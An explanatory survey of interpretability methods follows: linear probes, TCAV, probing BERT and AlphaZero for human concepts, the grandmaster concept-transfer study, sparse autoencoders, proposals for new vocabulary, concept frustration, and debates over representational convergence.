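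### Probes and concept vectors

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal activations contain a given concept. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on inputs labelled for the concept, and records the activations z of one layer. Training finds weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b predicts the label. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are near (3, 1) for chess positions with the king in check and near (1, 3) for other positions. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives a positive number for check and a negative number otherwise.

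Probes are usually linear because a more powerful probe could compute the concept itself, much as a hidden layer can compute XOR from its raw inputs. Researchers also train the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network, to check that the probe's success depends on the model's training.

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the concept. If a hidden unit copies one of the inputs but its outgoing weight is 0, a probe will recover that input perfectly from the unit, even though the unit has no effect on the answer.

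Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further with TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a model that recognises zebras, a user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. For each zebra photograph, the program then calculates

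S = (gradient of the zebra score) · v,

which is how fast the score rises as the activations move in the striped direction. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and 1 per unit of the second, S is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero. Any set of pictures produces some vector, even a random one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

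TCAV explains a model's output in terms of concepts such as stripes instead of pixels, and the user can choose the concept after the model is trained. But the vector for a concept may capture more than the user meant. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how closely they matched a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. A high TCAV score for "CEO" might therefore only show that the model responds to suits.

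A more direct test is to strengthen a concept inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed AlphaZero's activations towards vectors for known chess themes, such as using a vacant square. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, and the vectors that best identified a theme in new positions helped most.

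### Grammatical stages in BERT

Google's language model BERT had made separate taggers and parsers unnecessary for most tasks. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT had learned to do the same work internally. They froze a 24-layer BERT and trained probes for eight tasks, including parts of speech, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only BERT's representations of the words it was labeling, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

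"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (2019) measured where in BERT the information for each task became available. The probe first received the word embeddings alone, then one more layer at a time. The paper averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much that layer improved the probe's score. If layer 1 adds 6 points, layer 2 adds 3 and layer 3 adds 1, the average is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.5. Parts of speech had the lowest average, followed by phrases, links between words, semantic roles and coreference. Engineers had arranged the steps of older language-processing systems in roughly the same order.

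Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place, then changed the label to an organisation (the team) after identifying Toronto as the thing being smoked. In a traditional pipeline, a later tool usually couldn't correct an earlier one like this.

Tenney and colleagues caution that their probes don't show how BERT uses these patterns. Much of the grammar was easy to recover, since the probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the word embeddings alone. BERT also learned from 3.3 billion words that people wrote, so it is not very surprising that it picked up their grammar. A harder test is to look for human concepts in a program that has never received human examples.

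### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is such a program, because it learned chess only from games against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained it for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. They used a large collection of human games to test these copies for the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written formula and 116 other concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for each concept on each layer of each copy.

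Probes could recover many of the concepts from the trained network, but did poorly on the raw input and the untrained network. For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within a trained network, scores typically rose through the first ten of the 20 main blocks and then levelled off.

The team also looked for signs that AlphaZero used the concepts by fitting a weighted sum of six Stockfish terms to its estimates of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, mattered early in training. King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight after 32,000 steps. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the piece values ended up close to those that beginners learn.

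One term, imbalance, scores each side's mix of pieces. A probe could recover it from the early layers but not from the last main block, and it had almost no weight in the fitted sum. AlphaZero therefore seems to compute something related to imbalance without relying on it to judge a position, so the probe's result alone would have been misleading.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between the saved versions before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it understood material better, and that the next improvement came mostly from king safety. The fitted sum shows the same order.

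The match with human concepts was only partial. As AlphaZero got stronger, its internal version of Stockfish's threats term became more like the original and then less like it. In all 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score most overrated White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network had learned to look slightly ahead, which Stockfish's formula didn't need to do because Stockfish's search handled exchanges.

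Probes could therefore give players only an approximation of Stockfish's old table of named terms, which listed the parts that made up the score. A probe shows only what a person can recover from the network. Most of the patterns the team found in the later layers also remained unexplained.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Some of those unexplained patterns might be useful ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such ideas and teach them to some of the world's best players:

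1. The program collects positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, choose different moves.
2. It compares the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected. It then looks for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, for which v·z is higher at each step of the preferred continuation.
3. It tests whether the concept is teachable, using an earlier AlphaZero that seldom picks the final version's moves in positions that fit v. This student trains on some of those positions and takes a test on others. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games provide a comparison. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
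4. It tests whether the concept is new by trying to rebuild v from the network's main patterns of activity on AlphaZero's games, and then from those on grandmasters' games. It keeps v only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuild it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The last filter keeps ideas that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, so "absent from human games" is a matter of degree, and a grandmaster might still know some of these ideas.

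The four players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the acknowledgements in the 2023 version. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, without being told what the concepts were. They solved one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

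| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces, but warn that their description may be incomplete. The grandmaster went from none of four puzzles correct on this concept to two of four.

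Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but with that split, the standard error would be at least 0.3 if scores changed only by whole puzzles. The average gain is therefore less certain than the reported error suggests.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The players may have learned the particular concepts from AlphaZero's solutions, or they may just have realised that strange-looking moves were often right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players this strong. A control group could have studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions that shared no concept, as the comparison students did. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, because the puzzles varied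 in difficulty and the team divided them at random. The study is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a network's internal patterns, but it can't show that the grandmasters learned these 13 concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need a concept to look for, and the grandmaster study started from particular decisions. A *sparse autoencoder*, the tool that AnyBottle uses to list a network's patterns, needs neither. Its patterns can be clearer than single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder takes the layer's activations a and computes

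s = max(0, Wa + b),  â = sD,

where each row of D is a pattern and s gives the strength of each one. Training makes â close to a while keeping most of the strengths at zero. With two units, activations of (2, 2) could be 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), which uses two patterns, or 2 × (1, 1), which uses one. The autoencoder favours the second if (1, 1) is on its list.

Researchers have had some success with these lists, as with AnyBottle's small sets of concepts. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of the method to trace how a Claude model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found patterns for Texas between the question and the answer, and when they replaced these with patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is better evidence than a successful probe, because changing the concept changed the answer in the expected way.

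However, the lists are unstable. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that training the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starts can produce very different patterns. In one 2025 experiment they cite, only about 30% of the patterns matched between runs. They want methods that are mathematically guaranteed to find the same concepts each time. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

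A pattern that appears in only some runs may still help a person understand or change one model, but it is a poor candidate for a shared vocabulary because other researchers may not find it.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words are part of what makes AI hard to understand. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where the concepts seem to match. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would remind people that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. AlphaZero's version of "threats" is another example of such a difference.

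In a trial, researchers gave a language model new words by adding an embedding for each one and training only those embeddings. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could study the answers it produced. The first two words teach human concepts to the model, which is easier to check than teaching the model's concepts to people, because people already know what the words should mean.

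In a follow-up later in 2025, some of the same researchers asked models to explain such words. Some explanations included terms that people saw as unrelated to the word but that had a similar effect on the model. This supports the premise that human and model concepts differ, but it also shows that having a new word for a concept isn't enough for people to understand it.

One objection is that people can describe a new idea by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are clumsy, and that people couldn't easily talk about houses, or form words like "houseboat", if they had to describe a house every time. But the grandmasters learned from examples without having a word for what they were learning. Scientists can also sometimes describe a learned representation in existing words. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) give the example of a network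 that compresses a video of a pendulum into two numbers, the pendulum's angle and how fast that angle is changing. They also warn that an explanation can give people a false sense of understanding, and a new word could do that too.

### Concept frustration

People can't name a missing concept until they notice that something is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose looking for contradictions among the concepts people already have. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North and South Poles. On this person's map, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the person adds a third, depth.

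To find such cases in a network, the team compares the known concepts in a concept bottleneck model with the unnamed patterns from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose two known concepts have a similarity of −0.8, so they normally oppose each other, but an unnamed pattern has similarities of −0.6 and −0.7 with them. The product of the last two numbers is +0.42, which suggests that the known concepts should go together. Because this product and the known concepts' similarity have opposite signs, the pattern "frustrates" the pair, with a strength of 0.42. The similarities count only the directions in the network that affect its answer.

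In 50 simulations of each kind of world, frustration was higher in the round world, as expected. An ordinary similarity measure, which didn't use the answer, didn't reliably distinguish the two worlds. In tests on real text and images, adding a missing concept also changed how the model related the concepts it already had.

The method can show that a list of concepts is incomplete, but a person still has to work out what is missing. Parisini and colleagues knew in advance that the missing concept in their simulation was depth, but a doctor with an incomplete list of symptoms would not know which one was missing. The unnamed patterns also come from a sparse autoencoder, so training it from a different random start might reveal different contradictions.

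### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more hopeful view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they are all learning a model of the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea that what people perceive are shadows of a single deeper reality. If the hypothesis is right and that world also shapes human concepts, the gap between people and machines might shrink without new words.

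Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that this kind of convergence happens automatically. They expect networks to keep using patterns that people can't perceive, as in adversarial examples, and think the gap will widen as machines outperform people at more tasks.

A common way to test the hypothesis is to give a set of photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare which items each model represents as similar. If three of a photograph's five nearest neighbours match those of its caption, the overlap for that item is 0.6. Other tests, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities at once.

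*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores on such tests by chance. With a fixed number of test items, the chance level of CKA rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher for the deeper models even if they are unrelated.

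To correct for this, the team repeatedly shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their captions, recalculated the score each time, and counted only agreement above what shuffling produced. The trend towards convergence in measures like CKA then largely disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, but the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other.

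Sharing nearest neighbours is a fairly weak form of agreement. If one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 10, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, although the third is much further away in the second. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank measures of agreement from weak to strong and criticise the original hypothesis for claiming strong agreement on the basis of a weak measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, because neighbour overlap is local and depends on relations between items, while CKA is global and depends on exact geometry. The paper argues that models converge more on structure than on geometry, so Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement may not be the right one.

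Convergence may also not extend to reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models agreed most in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems that they got wrong. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from the shared design. CKA is one of the measures that chance can inflate, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

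AlphaZero's training runs also show that similar programs can learn to favour different moves. In one well-known chess opening, one run gave a reply 93% probability, while another gave it less than 6%. Many experts consider that reply and the second run's favourite equally good, so both runs may have learned to evaluate the position equally well.

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they had learned the concepts people use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't establish what a representation is about. Two networks trained on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow might form nearly identical representations, and both might respond to "wolf or snow" instead of "wolf". Several network designs also learned the same patterns, invisible to people, that Ilyas and colleagues found. To find out whether a model's concept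 matches a human one, researchers have to compare the model's responses with people's, including on cases where the two possible concepts give different answers, such as a snowy scene without a wolf.
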